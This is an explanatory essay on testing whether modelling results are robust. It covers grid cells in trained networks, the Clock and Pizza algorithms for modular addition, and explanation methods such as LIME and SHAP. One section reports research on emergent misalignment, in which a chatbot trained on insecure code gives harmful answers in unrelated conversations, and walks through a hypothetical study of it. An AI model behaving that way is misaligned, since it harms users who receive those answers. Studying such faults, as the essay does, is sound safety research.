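A disagreement can also reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed. Using a model, Kevin Zollman found that a scientific community can be more likely to settle on the better theory if its members share less information. Houkes and colleagues report that several other simulations agreed with his results, but that Borg and colleagues failed to reproduce them in a model where scientists exchange arguments. Borg and colleagues traced the difference to assumptions that the earlier models lacked, which helped specify the kinds of research Zollman's results apply to.

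| Outcome | What the analyst may conclude | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The variants cover every possibility and all agree | The shared core implies the result | Look for evidence that the core is true of the target system |
| The variants cover some possibilities and all agree | The result does not need the assumptions that changed | Change an assumption that every variant shares |
| The variants agree but share data, code or a selection rule | The agreement may be worth little more than one variant | Compare their errors, and add a variant from a different source |
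| The result survives without its supposed cause | The model does not need that cause to produce the result | Look for direct evidence of the cause in the target system |
| The result disappears with one false assumption, and the variant otherwise works | The result is probably an artefact of that assumption | Restore the assumption and confirm that the result returns |
| The result holds under some realistic conditions and fails or reverses under others | The claim applies only under the first set of conditions | Find out which conditions the target system meets |
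| The variant also fails at something any working version must do | Nothing about the result | Repair the variant and run it again |
| The uncertainty is too wide to tell whether the result held | Nothing yet | Run more seeds or collect more data |

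## Neural networks as models of the brain: the grid-cell results

Since 2022, neuroscientists have disagreed about whether a well-known result from neural networks is robust. The result is that networks trained to track their own position develop units that behave like grid cells, apparently without researchers designing the networks to produce them. Grid cells are found in a part of the brain that helps rats and other mammals keep track of where they are.

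### Grid cells and path integration

When a rat explores a box, each grid cell in its brain fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules. The cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and the lattice spacing increases by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

A single grid cell cannot show where the rat is, because it fires in many places, but modules with different spacings can do so together. If one module's pattern repeats every 3 metres along a corridor and another's every 4 metres, the combination repeats only every 12 metres.

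Many researchers think that grid cells serve path integration, working out a position by adding up one's own movements. Someone who walks three steps north and four steps east in the dark can work out that they are five steps from where they started. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why a module suits this task. When the animal moves north, the next cell to fire is the one whose lattice is shifted north by that distance, whichever of the first cell's spots the animal was in. They also cite evidence that damage to the brain region containing grid cells impairs path integration, but agreed that they had overstated it after peer reviewers objected that experiments can hardly isolate path integration from other abilities.

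In 2018, Cueva and Wei reported grid-like units in networks they had trained to path integrate, and Banino and colleagues separately reported the same. If the task alone produces grids, that could explain why evolution produced them too. But according to Sorscher, Mel and colleagues' *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Cueva and Wei's grids were square, and Banino and colleagues' were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular triangular lattices, which neuroscientists call hexagonal because each firing spot has six nearest neighbours.

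### How the output encoding can produce a grid

To train such a network, researchers have to choose how its output will represent position. The output could be two coordinates, or a distance and an angle from a home point. Most of the grid-cell studies instead used simulated place cells. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular spot, so each output unit is trained to be most active in its own spot.

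The researchers also have to choose how a unit's activity changes with distance from its spot. With a Gaussian encoding, activity peaks at the spot and fades smoothly to zero. With a difference of Gaussians, they subtract a wider, lower Gaussian from the first, which leaves a ring of negative activity around the spot. This arrangement is called centre-surround.

Sorscher and colleagues, who first set out their theory in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, explain why this choice matters. Any pattern of activity across the floor is a sum of waves, and the encoding rewards the network for using some wavelengths more than others. Suppose the spots cover the floor evenly, the walls have no effect, and the surround is twice as wide as the centre. If the centre is r times as high as the surround, the reward for waves of length L is proportional to

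(r e^(−u) − 4e^(−4u))², where u = 2π²σ²/L²

and σ is the width of the centre. A completely flat pattern has u = 0. If r is 4, the reward for a flat pattern is zero and the greatest reward is for waves about 6.5σ long, or 78 cm when σ is 12 cm. If r is 1, the greatest reward is for a flat pattern. Without the surround, only the first term remains, and the flat pattern wins again.

Waves of the favoured length can run in any direction. Two at right angles add up to a square grid, and three at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal one. If each wave varies between −1 and 1, the square grid varies between −2 and 2, and the hexagonal one between −1.5 and 3. The hexagonal grid falls less far below zero, so it needs less correction in a network whose units cannot have negative activity. This constraint is easy to justify because real nerve cells cannot fire at negative rates either.

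The calculation does not involve movement, so a hexagonal grid could come from the shape of the outputs whether or not the network has to path integrate.

### A test with 11,000 networks

For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to track an animal's position in a simulated room 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture, the function each unit applies to its inputs, the optimizer, loss, seed and encoding of position. For the place-cell encodings, they also varied the width of the bumps, the size of the surround and the number of spots per unit.

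A network counted as a path integrator if its average error was below 10 cm. Each unit received a grid score, which measures how close its activity map comes to the sixfold symmetry of a hexagonal lattice. A network counted as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold.

The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, and about 10 per cent of those had grid-like units. The criterion was generous, because a network needed only one unit above the threshold to count. If one unit in a thousand passed by luck, a network with 1,024 units would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one.

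Schaeffer and colleagues did not have the resources to test every combination of settings, so they concentrated on those close to settings that had produced grids before. Because the networks were not a random sample, the 10 per cent is not the probability that a path-integrating network develops grids. Comparing the encodings is more informative, since most networks learned to track position whichever encoding they used.

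| Encoding of position | Hexagonal grids |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, or distance and angle | No |
| Gaussian bumps | Almost never |
| Centre-surround bumps, as in the earlier studies' code | Yes with suitable settings, but almost always with one spacing per network |
| Centre-surround bumps, as the earlier papers described them | No |
| Centre-surround bumps of mixed sizes, with several spots per unit | No |

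The third and fourth rows differ because of a detail that the earlier papers left out. Those papers described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights (r = 1), but their code used a difference of softmaxes, which first scales each Gaussian so that its values over all the output units add up to 1. A Gaussian twice as wide covers four times the area, so this scaling makes it about a quarter as high, and r is about 4. Anyone who followed the published description would have failed to reproduce the grids.

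The last row is closest to real place cells, which often have several spots and whose spots vary in size. Schaeffer and colleagues gave each output unit four spots on average. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

The spacing of the grids also depended on the encoding. Wider bumps produced wider grids, so a researcher could get almost any spacing by choosing the bump width. A match between a network's spacing and a rat's would therefore not count as a successful prediction.

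### The reply and the rejoinder

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory predicted these results. They argued that hexagonal grids appear robustly when the theory's conditions hold and fail to appear when they don't. The main conditions are centre-surround outputs and units without negative activity. This is, in effect, a conditional claim of the kind that Weisberg calls a robust theorem.

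Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, argued that this conditional claim is false. They had trained 1,086 networks with differences of Gaussians that met the theory's condition on wavelengths. Only one did as well as the networks with the difference of softmaxes, and two others with the same settings as that one but different random seeds did badly. Units without negative activity produced square grids as well as hexagonal ones, although the theory predicts that they favour hexagonal grids.

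The two groups also disagreed about Gaussian outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Sorscher's group claimed in its reply that these could produce grids with the right settings, and released code to show it. The code produced lattices, but they were square, and the network had a more complicated architecture. It also used dropout, which randomly switched off half the units in the grid layer during training. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced or removed the dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the network still tracked position well.

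The disagreement about the width of the bumps is partly about the range tested. The reply reported that grids survived changes in the width between 11 and 13 cm, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had tested widths from 8 to 20 cm and found the grids fragile. These findings could both be correct if grids appear only in a narrow band around 12 cm, but in an online summary of their 2022 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues contradict the reply directly, saying that moving the width from 12 cm to 11 or 13 cm is enough to remove the grids. Their networks were also smaller, with 1,024 units against 4,096 in the reply, but they still found the grids fragile when they repeated their test with 4,096 units.

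### What the dispute is about

The two sides agree on more than the tone of their papers suggests. Both accept that networks can path integrate without grids, and that the shape of the outputs largely determines whether hexagonal grids appear. They disagree about how reliably grids appear when the outputs have the right shape. A third group could settle much of this disagreement by running both sets of code with the same widths and seeds and scoring the grids in the same way.

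Much of the rest of the dispute is about how to word the result being tested. Banino and colleagues wrote that grids "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". "Generic" implies any reasonable architecture and any reasonable way of reporting position, and over that range the result is clearly fragile. Sorscher and colleagues' 2023 paper makes a narrower claim in one place, a short introduction that calls centre-surround outputs essential. But its highlights mention only path integration and the absence of negative activity, and its summary refers to "simple biologically plausible constraints", so a reader of those parts could easily take away the broader claim.

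The narrower claim is useful to neuroscientists only if the brain meets its conditions. Dorrell and Whittington think the need for finely tuned settings is not a decisive objection, because the brain could use those settings. They are right that a result that holds only over a narrow range of settings can still apply to a system within that range. They consider the centre-surround outputs a much more serious problem. Gaussian bumps fit recorded place cells better, and many of the more realistic encodings do not produce grids. Unless someone finds evidence of the required surround in the brain, the hexagonal grids in these networks look like an artefact of the output encoding.

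Researchers already knew what grid cells looked like when they chose the encodings, so obtaining grids was a weaker test than predicting them would have been. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, commenting for the McGovern Institute, called this "postdiction" and noted that networks have so many parameters that it is not surprising when they reproduce a known result. Older models of grid cells, in which researchers set the connections by hand, also assumed the grids from the start. But those models also predicted that the relationships between grid cells would stay the same in different environments and during sleep, which experiments later confirmed.

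### Taking away the task

If path integration is the supposed cause of the grids, one test is to remove it. Sorscher and colleagues trained a simple network that received place-cell activity as input but no information about movement. With a centre-surround encoding and a constraint against negative values, it also developed hexagonal grids. Individual units can therefore develop a hexagonal pattern without path integration.

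But path integration does seem to affect how the lattices align. Dorrell and Whittington point out that without it, the lattices fall into two groups, rotated 30 degrees relative to each other. In the brain, lattices in the same module point in nearly the same direction. When researchers add path integration to the same kind of encoding, the lattices line up.

This difference arises because a shared lattice allows the same rule for updating position to work everywhere, which helps with path integration. If the only aim is to record position, sharing a lattice is wasteful, because when one cell responds the same way to two positions, so does every other cell in the module. Rotating some of the lattices would help distinguish those positions.

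Whether path integration matters therefore depends on which result is being tested. Some units have hexagonal patterns even without it, but it helps the units form an aligned module. Someone who measured only each unit's grid score would miss this contribution.

The tolerance for alignment also needs to be set carefully. One of Dorrell and Whittington's peer reviewers cited recent recordings in which orientation and spacing varied slightly but consistently within a module. A model with perfectly aligned lattices would match those recordings slightly less well than one with a little variation.

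A third version of the result requires several modules with different spacings, as in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models of this general type in which several modules emerge as the best solution without being built in: their own and one by Schaeffer and colleagues. Both combine path integration with a reward for telling positions apart that stops increasing once two positions are distinct enough. That reward encourages the network to use combinations of cells. Since grids emerged in their own model, Schaeffer and colleagues were not criticizing earlier work on the grounds that grids can never emerge from training. Their model also includes several other constraints, and researchers would have to vary these in turn to find out which are necessary for the modules to emerge.

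Even a network with convincing grid units may not use them as the brain does. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which standard path-integrating networks developed both grid units and units with striped activity. The striped units seemed to do the path integration, and the networks could still do it without the grid units. In the leading hand-built model, by contrast, the grid cells are essential. A researcher claiming that a network explains grid cells should therefore also switch off the grid units and check whether the network can still track position.

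### Networks that predict brain recordings

Researchers also judge network models of the brain by how well they predict brain recordings, usually with a linear regression that treats each brain response as a weighted sum of the activities of a network's units. One earlier study found that path-integrating networks predicted recordings from a mouse's grid-cell region almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in such networks.

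They suspect that the regression rewards variety instead of similarity to the brain. A network whose units vary in many different ways gives the regression more to work with. A common measure of this variety is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the amount of variation in one independent direction. Four directions with equal variation give a ratio of 4. If one of the four has nine times as much variation as each of the others, the ratio is only 1.7. Across architectures, networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse recordings better. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that this correlation was preliminary, though other groups have found similar patterns for vision and hearing.

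A study of human vision provides further evidence that models that predict well can still differ in important ways. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, used 14 image-recognition networks to predict brain scans of four people looking at 1,000 pictures. They focused on areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. The networks predicted the responses about equally well, so accuracy alone gave almost no reason to prefer one.

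McNeal and Ratan Murty then searched for changes to each picture that were too faint for people to notice but would alter a network's prediction as much as possible. In one example, such a change to a picture of a face pushed the predicted response of the face area far outside its expected range, while shuffled noise of the same strength had little or no effect. The networks differed much more in their sensitivity to these changes than in their accuracy, and a change that disrupted one network's predictions often failed to disrupt another's. Networks trained to resist such changes gave much steadier predictions and predicted the brain scans about as well as the other networks.

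The accuracy of the predictions is therefore robust to the choice of network, but the image details that drive the predictions differ between networks. A neuroscientist who used one of these networks to find out which details excite the face area could get an answer that applied only to that network. Comparing several equally accurate networks would reveal the problem.

The study does not show directly that the fragile networks are inaccurate models of the brain. The scans recorded responses only to the original pictures, and McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge that nobody knows how these brain areas respond to the targeted noise. A large effect on the face area would be surprising, since people cannot see the change, but ruling it out would require scanning people while they look at the altered pictures.

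### Explaining what languages have in common

Linguists face a similar question about encodings when they use models of learning to explain features that languages share. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) discuss words such as "every", "some" and "many". If many people in Amsterdam ride a heavy bike to work, then many ride a bike to work. "Few" supports the reverse inference, since if few people ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy one. Linguists call words that support either kind of inference monotone. "An even number of" supports neither, and no language is known to have a simple word for it.

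One proposed explanation is that monotone meanings are easier to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik use computational models to test explanations of this kind, and they advise weakening the models' idealizing assumptions to check whether the explanations still hold.

One such assumption is about which words belong to the category. "Only" appears to violate another proposed universal about the same class of words, and some linguists respond that it does not belong to the class. They may be right, but a universal is not robust if its supporters can reclassify every exception. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also measure how monotone a meaning is on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps show how serious an exception would be.

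The grid-cell dispute suggests also varying how a network's input is encoded. Suppose researchers train a network to judge whether "at least three" or "an even number of" describes a scene. If they present the scene as a row of objects, the network can stop counting at three for "at least three", but has to keep track until the end of the row for "an even number of". If they present the number of objects in binary, "an even number of" becomes the easier meaning, because the network only has to read the last digit. Before attributing the difference in difficulty to the meanings themselves, the researchers would need evidence that people take in scenes more like the row of objects than the binary number.

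## Small experiments and explanations as stand-ins for large AI systems

Neuroscientists and linguists use neural networks to learn about animals and people. Similarly, AI researchers use small networks and simple explanations to learn about large AI systems. A finding about one of these stand-ins may be an artefact of what the stand-in leaves out.

### A network that adds on a clock face

Modular addition works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1 because the count starts again after 12. In general, a + b modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n.

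Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to add modulo 113. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized these pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

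By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds. It first places each number on a circle, so that a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network then adds the two angles with a standard identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

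and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 1, for example, the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

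Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is good evidence about only one network, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether others add in the same way by varying the seed, the number of layers, the modulus and the share of the pairs used for training. Four more seeds produced networks with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed from seed to seed. But when they trained with weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero), every network that learned to add used some version of the same algorithm.

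Grokking itself was less robust. Networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs learned the general solution without delay, as did networks that added modulo 401. With a modulus of 53, the networks only memorized their training pairs until the researchers increased the weight decay.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

The networks in these tests all had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in the input contributes to the next step. Attention gives a network an easy way to multiply, and the identity above requires multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar network with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. It learned to add modulo 59 by a different method.

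They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza also places the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a twelve-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, 1 and 3 lie at 30 and 90 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60 degrees. The numbers 10 and 6 lie at 300 and 180 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 240 degrees. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, which runs through two opposite slices of the circle, so the network can find the sum by working out which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

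This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. A second circle can help. If each hour on it is 60 degrees instead of 30, then 1 and 7 fall on the same spot, and their midpoint is as far from the centre as possible.

The scores show this weakness. The Clock scores an answer as cos(w(a + b − c)), and the Pizza scores it as

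|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor shrinks to zero as the numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart. The network with ordinary attention did not show this pattern.

The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the restricted network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. A researcher who had never thought of the Pizza formula might have accepted 75 per cent as a reasonable fit. Nanda and colleagues tested a network, trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, for which the Clock formula accounts for only 64 per cent of the variation in scores. They still counted this network as using a version of their algorithm, and a separate measurement inside it fitted much better, at 94 per cent. But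 they stated no tolerance, so it is hard to say what they would have counted as a different algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, and found sharp switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and others used more complicated methods in which the numbers do not form a circle. The claim that small transformers learn the Clock therefore holds across many seeds and moduli but fails when attention changes.

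### A possible common core

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one more general procedure. They base this procedure on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, four numbers from 0 to 11 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 (1, 4, 7 and 10), but only 4 also leaves no remainder when divided by 4.

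A network could add modulo 66 in this way, because 66 is 6 times 11. A unit with a frequency of 11 responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. But 67 is prime, so no unit can sort the numbers from 0 to 66 into equal groups by their remainders. A unit with a frequency of 11 can still respond strongly to some numbers, less strongly to others and not at all to the rest. McCracken and colleagues call the numbers that activate such a unit an approximate coset. Each frequency leaves a different set of likely answers, and the network outputs the one that fits best overall.

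This procedure needs few frequencies. By McCracken and colleagues' theorem, four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer will outscore every other by a tenth of the maximum score when the modulus is 59. Eight are enough for a modulus of 5,900.

McCracken and colleagues tested their account on transformers with and without ordinary attention, and on simpler networks without any attention, using one to four layers and both prime and composite moduli. In the first layer, nearly all units responded in simple waves, and replacing the units with exact waves usually left the network's accuracy intact. Deeper layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable table for converting the inputs into lists of numbers learned every possible frequency (29 for a modulus of 59), whereas the others learned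 only a small number. Adding either a layer or a table reduced the number of frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

| Result | Condition that changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses particular frequencies | Seed | The frequencies changed |
| The network memorizes long before it generalizes | Share of pairs used for training, modulus | The delay disappeared in some cases |
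| The network uses the Clock | Attention | The Pizza replaced it |
| The network uses only a few frequencies | Depth, trainable table | One kind of shallow network used them all |
| First-layer units respond in waves | Architecture, depth, modulus | The result held almost everywhere |

More abstract descriptions survive more changes but give less information. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing a circle requires knowing whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues' general procedure does not distinguish the two. Whether the algorithm is robust therefore depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" includes.

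Choosing the level of abstraction after seeing the results is also risky, because almost any set of findings will fit a sufficiently loose description. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem wherever the modulus allowed it. When the networks also used frequencies that did not divide the modulus, the researchers widened the idea from exact groups to approximate ones. This was a sensible response to the evidence, but their conjecture that networks will use similar structures for a large class of other operations, known as groups, is a better test because they had not examined most of those operations when they made it.

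### When the analysis creates the artefact

Modular multiplication at first seemed to be an exception to this pattern. Networks can learn it, but researchers who looked for frequencies in the trained networks found all of them at once, which suggested a different algorithm that was much harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this finding was an artefact of the analysis, which used a mathematical tool suited to addition.

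Writing each number as a power of the same base turns multiplication modulo a prime into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 3² is 2, 3³ is 6 and 3⁵ is 5. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5, and 3⁵ gives the answer, 5. Only a few frequencies remain when the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size. The network seems to use a version of the Clock on the exponents.

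The trained network was the same in both analyses, so varying its seed or architecture might never have revealed the mistake. The method of analysis is therefore another condition to vary. Analyses also disagreed about networks that learn to combine reorderings of a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, one team proposed a single algorithm for both these networks and modular addition, but Stander and colleagues then analyzed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different algorithm.

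Researchers have begun to test more kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise, on a version of the task that uses pictures to represent the numbers. It also finds periodic features that combine through trigonometric identities. The detailed analysis covers the simplest case, where each number always has the same picture, so the change from the original task is fairly mild.

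All of these networks learned a single exact operation from scratch. A chatbot learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, where most sums are not modular and some are wrong. The experiments therefore don't establish which algorithm a chatbot uses to add, but they are a good reason for caution with larger networks, because they show that researchers can mistake one algorithm for another even in a tiny network with a known task.

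### Small chatbots as models of large ones

Safety researchers can build a closer stand-in for a large language model by training a small one to have a fault they worry about in large ones. One such fault is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations.

Suppose a team trains a chatbot with 1 billion weights on insecure programs. The chatbot then gives harmful answers to 12 per cent of ordinary questions, up from 1 per cent. The result under test is that this kind of training raises the rate of harmful answers, and the team will count any rise of at least five percentage points as the same result.

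The team should first check the scoring. If a second language model grades the answers, it may count stray fragments of insecure code as harmful replies. Suppose 8 of every 12 answers marked as harmful are such fragments. The true rate is then 4 per cent, a rise of only three points, and the result fails before the team has varied anything about the chatbot.

If the result passes this check, the team next trains the same chatbot on an equal number of secure programs as a control. A similar rise in harmful answers would suggest that further training on any code, secure or not, weakens the chatbot's earlier safety training. The team can also replace the insecure code with another narrow bad task, such as giving poor medical advice, to test whether the effect depends on code.

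Size is harder to vary far enough. If the rise is about ten points in chatbots with 1, 3 and 10 billion weights, the result is robust over a tenfold range of sizes. A chatbot with a trillion weights is a hundred times larger than the largest of these, and its developers have probably given it more safety training as well. A steady result in the small models is some reason to test the large one, but weak evidence of what the test will find.

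Testing models from several developers may show that the effect is uncommon. If it appears in two chatbots out of ten, the results still support the claim that some chatbots misbehave after this training, but the claim that chatbots in general do so is fragile. If the team had drawn the ten at random from all chatbots, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that show the effect would run from about 3 to 56 per cent. The uncertainty is greater in practice because the chatbots tested are not a random sample and many share training data. The team would learn more by finding out what the two have in common. If both come from the same developer, they may be closer to one independent case than two.

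In all of these tests, the team deliberately trains the fault into the chatbot. Varying the chatbot's size, developer and task can show how widely such training has this effect, but not how often ordinary training produces the same fault, because nobody in the experiment trains a chatbot in the ordinary way and then checks for the fault.

### Explanations as idealized models

Researchers can also build a simple model of a large network's decisions instead of building a smaller network. To explain why a network refused a loan, for example, the well-known method LIME makes many small changes to the application, records how the network responds, and fits a simple equation in which each feature, such as income or debt, has its own weight. The applicant might then learn that debt counted most.

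Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that an explanation like this can provide real understanding, even though the equation works quite differently from the network and sometimes predicts different decisions. Critics call the explanation a mere rationalization because of these two features, but Fleisher replies that scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law is a false description of real gases and sometimes predicts their pressure badly, yet people who learn it understand gases better than they did before.

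Fleisher describes three benefits of idealizations, which are also signs that a falsehood in a model is an idealization and not a mistake. An idealization can make the model simple enough to understand. It can flag a factor as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, as the ideal gas law does when it sets the forces between molecules to zero. It can also remove a factor that matters, to make another pattern easier to see. For example, biologists who study why vampire bats share food use models with infinitely many bats that reproduce asexually.

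He argues that LIME has all three. Its equation is simple, it sets the influence of minor features to zero, and it ignores what would happen if the application were very different. A large change in the number of previous loans might reverse the decision, but it is usually more useful for an applicant to know that a slightly higher income would.

Fleisher accepts that these signs are not proof, since a bad model can be simple too. He also concedes that different explanation methods often disagree about the same decision. Successful explanations may be rare now, he says, but he claims that nothing rules them out in principle. This does not settle whether the simplifications in a particular explanation are harmless.

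### Testing whether a simplification deceives

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to find out. Like Fleisher, she thinks that falsehood alone does not make an explanation bad. But she argues that he shows only that methods such as LIME aim at successful idealization, not that they achieve it. Her example of a failure is a nitrogen pollution model from the Dutch health institute RIVM, which assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres while nitrogen from farms spread much further. The assumption saved computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed it.

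Sullivan's framework begins with the purpose of the explanation, because a developer looking for errors and an applicant trying to reverse a decision need to know different things. The researcher then has to justify the type of idealization, choose a rule for testing it, and check that the explanation's readers understand its limits. This last step matters more for explanations of networks than for models of gases, because a physicist knows that molecules interact, while an applicant who reads that previous loans had no influence may take it literally.

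Sullivan considers three rules for explanations meant to isolate the features that make a difference. The first requires an explanation to give the same output as the network for every input. LIME fails this, and she cites a comparison in which even the best method agreed with the network only about 85 per cent of the time. Even perfect agreement would not be enough. If every infected patient in a set of test X-rays has both cloudy lungs and a hospital's printed letter, the rule "cloudy lungs mean infection" will match a network that relies only on the letter.

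The second rule is to remove the features that are irrelevant according to the explanation and check that the network's decision stays the same. Removing them one at a time is not enough, because a network that can use either the letter or the dark border on an X-ray keeps its decision until both are gone. The check therefore has to cover every combination of these features, and ten features have 1,023 combinations. Covering part of an image can also change the decision by producing an image unlike any in the training data, so a changed decision does not always mean that the covered part mattered.

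The third rule relaxes either of the others by requiring it to hold only with a certain probability. That may be good enough for a developer looking for errors, but an applicant wants to know the actual reason for a refusal, not the most probable one.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides the credit for a decision among the features, often fail as idealizations by these standards. She knew of no experiment that applied the second rule, so on this point she relies on less direct evidence from other researchers, who had built networks for which LIME and SHAP failed to show the feature that mattered most.

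An explanation that passes these tests still describes only the network, and *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* points out that the same is true of detailed accounts of a network's inner workings. Nanda and colleagues' account of the Clock is unusually detailed, and their network adds almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that people add by multiplying sines and cosines. The account could suggest a hypothesis about how people add, but psychologists would have to test it on people.

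### Agreement between explanation methods

Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare with their own. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore propose two criteria that do not require one: different methods should agree with one another, and each should be reliable by itself.

Agreement between methods is a robustness claim in which the varied condition is the explanation method. Let E₁(z) and E₂(z) be two methods' explanations of a decision z, translated into a common format. They agree if

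d(E₁(z), E₂(z)) < ε,

where d measures the difference between them and ε is the tolerance. If one method gives debt 60 per cent of the credit for a refusal and another gives it 50 per cent, they agree under a tolerance of 15 points but not under one of 5. The methods must also have the same goal. Comparing an explanation of one decision with an explanation of the whole network would be pointless.

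Schuster and Boge add that the methods should give different explanations for clearly different decisions or networks. This condition rules out cases such as two methods that always highlight the middle of an image, which would agree perfectly but reveal nothing about the network.

The second criterion applies the same two requirements to a single method, which should explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Schuster and Boge would check this first and then compare only the methods that pass, because unreliable methods can agree by accident.

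Their paper collects several failures, many involving saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. In one study, most types of map looked very similar for a trained network and an untrained one with random weights, so the maps could hardly have shown what the trained network had learned. In another, adding a constant to every input changed several kinds of map even though the network's predictions stayed the same. LIME and SHAP also rarely agreed with each other in some studies.

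These failures are stronger evidence than a success would be. If a method gives the same map for a trained and an untrained network, it is not explaining what the trained one learned. But a method that passes both criteria can still be wrong, because several methods can share a false assumption, just as several models can. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and that nobody has yet measured how often explanations that meet their criteria are right.

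The criteria also depend on how researchers measure similarity. Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing two networks' outputs will usually be enough, though researchers sometimes have to consider the architecture too. This exception matters because two networks can give nearly identical answers to every sum while using different algorithms, such as the Clock and the Pizza. Researchers who compared only the answers would expect similar explanations and would rate a method lower for correctly telling the two networks apart.

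Networks trained to add numbers could help test the criteria, because researchers know a good deal about how they work. A team could apply several explanation methods to Clock and Pizza networks and check whether the methods that meet both criteria identify the right algorithm more often. The test would not vary the size of the network or the difficulty of the task, so a method that passed could still fail on a chatbot.
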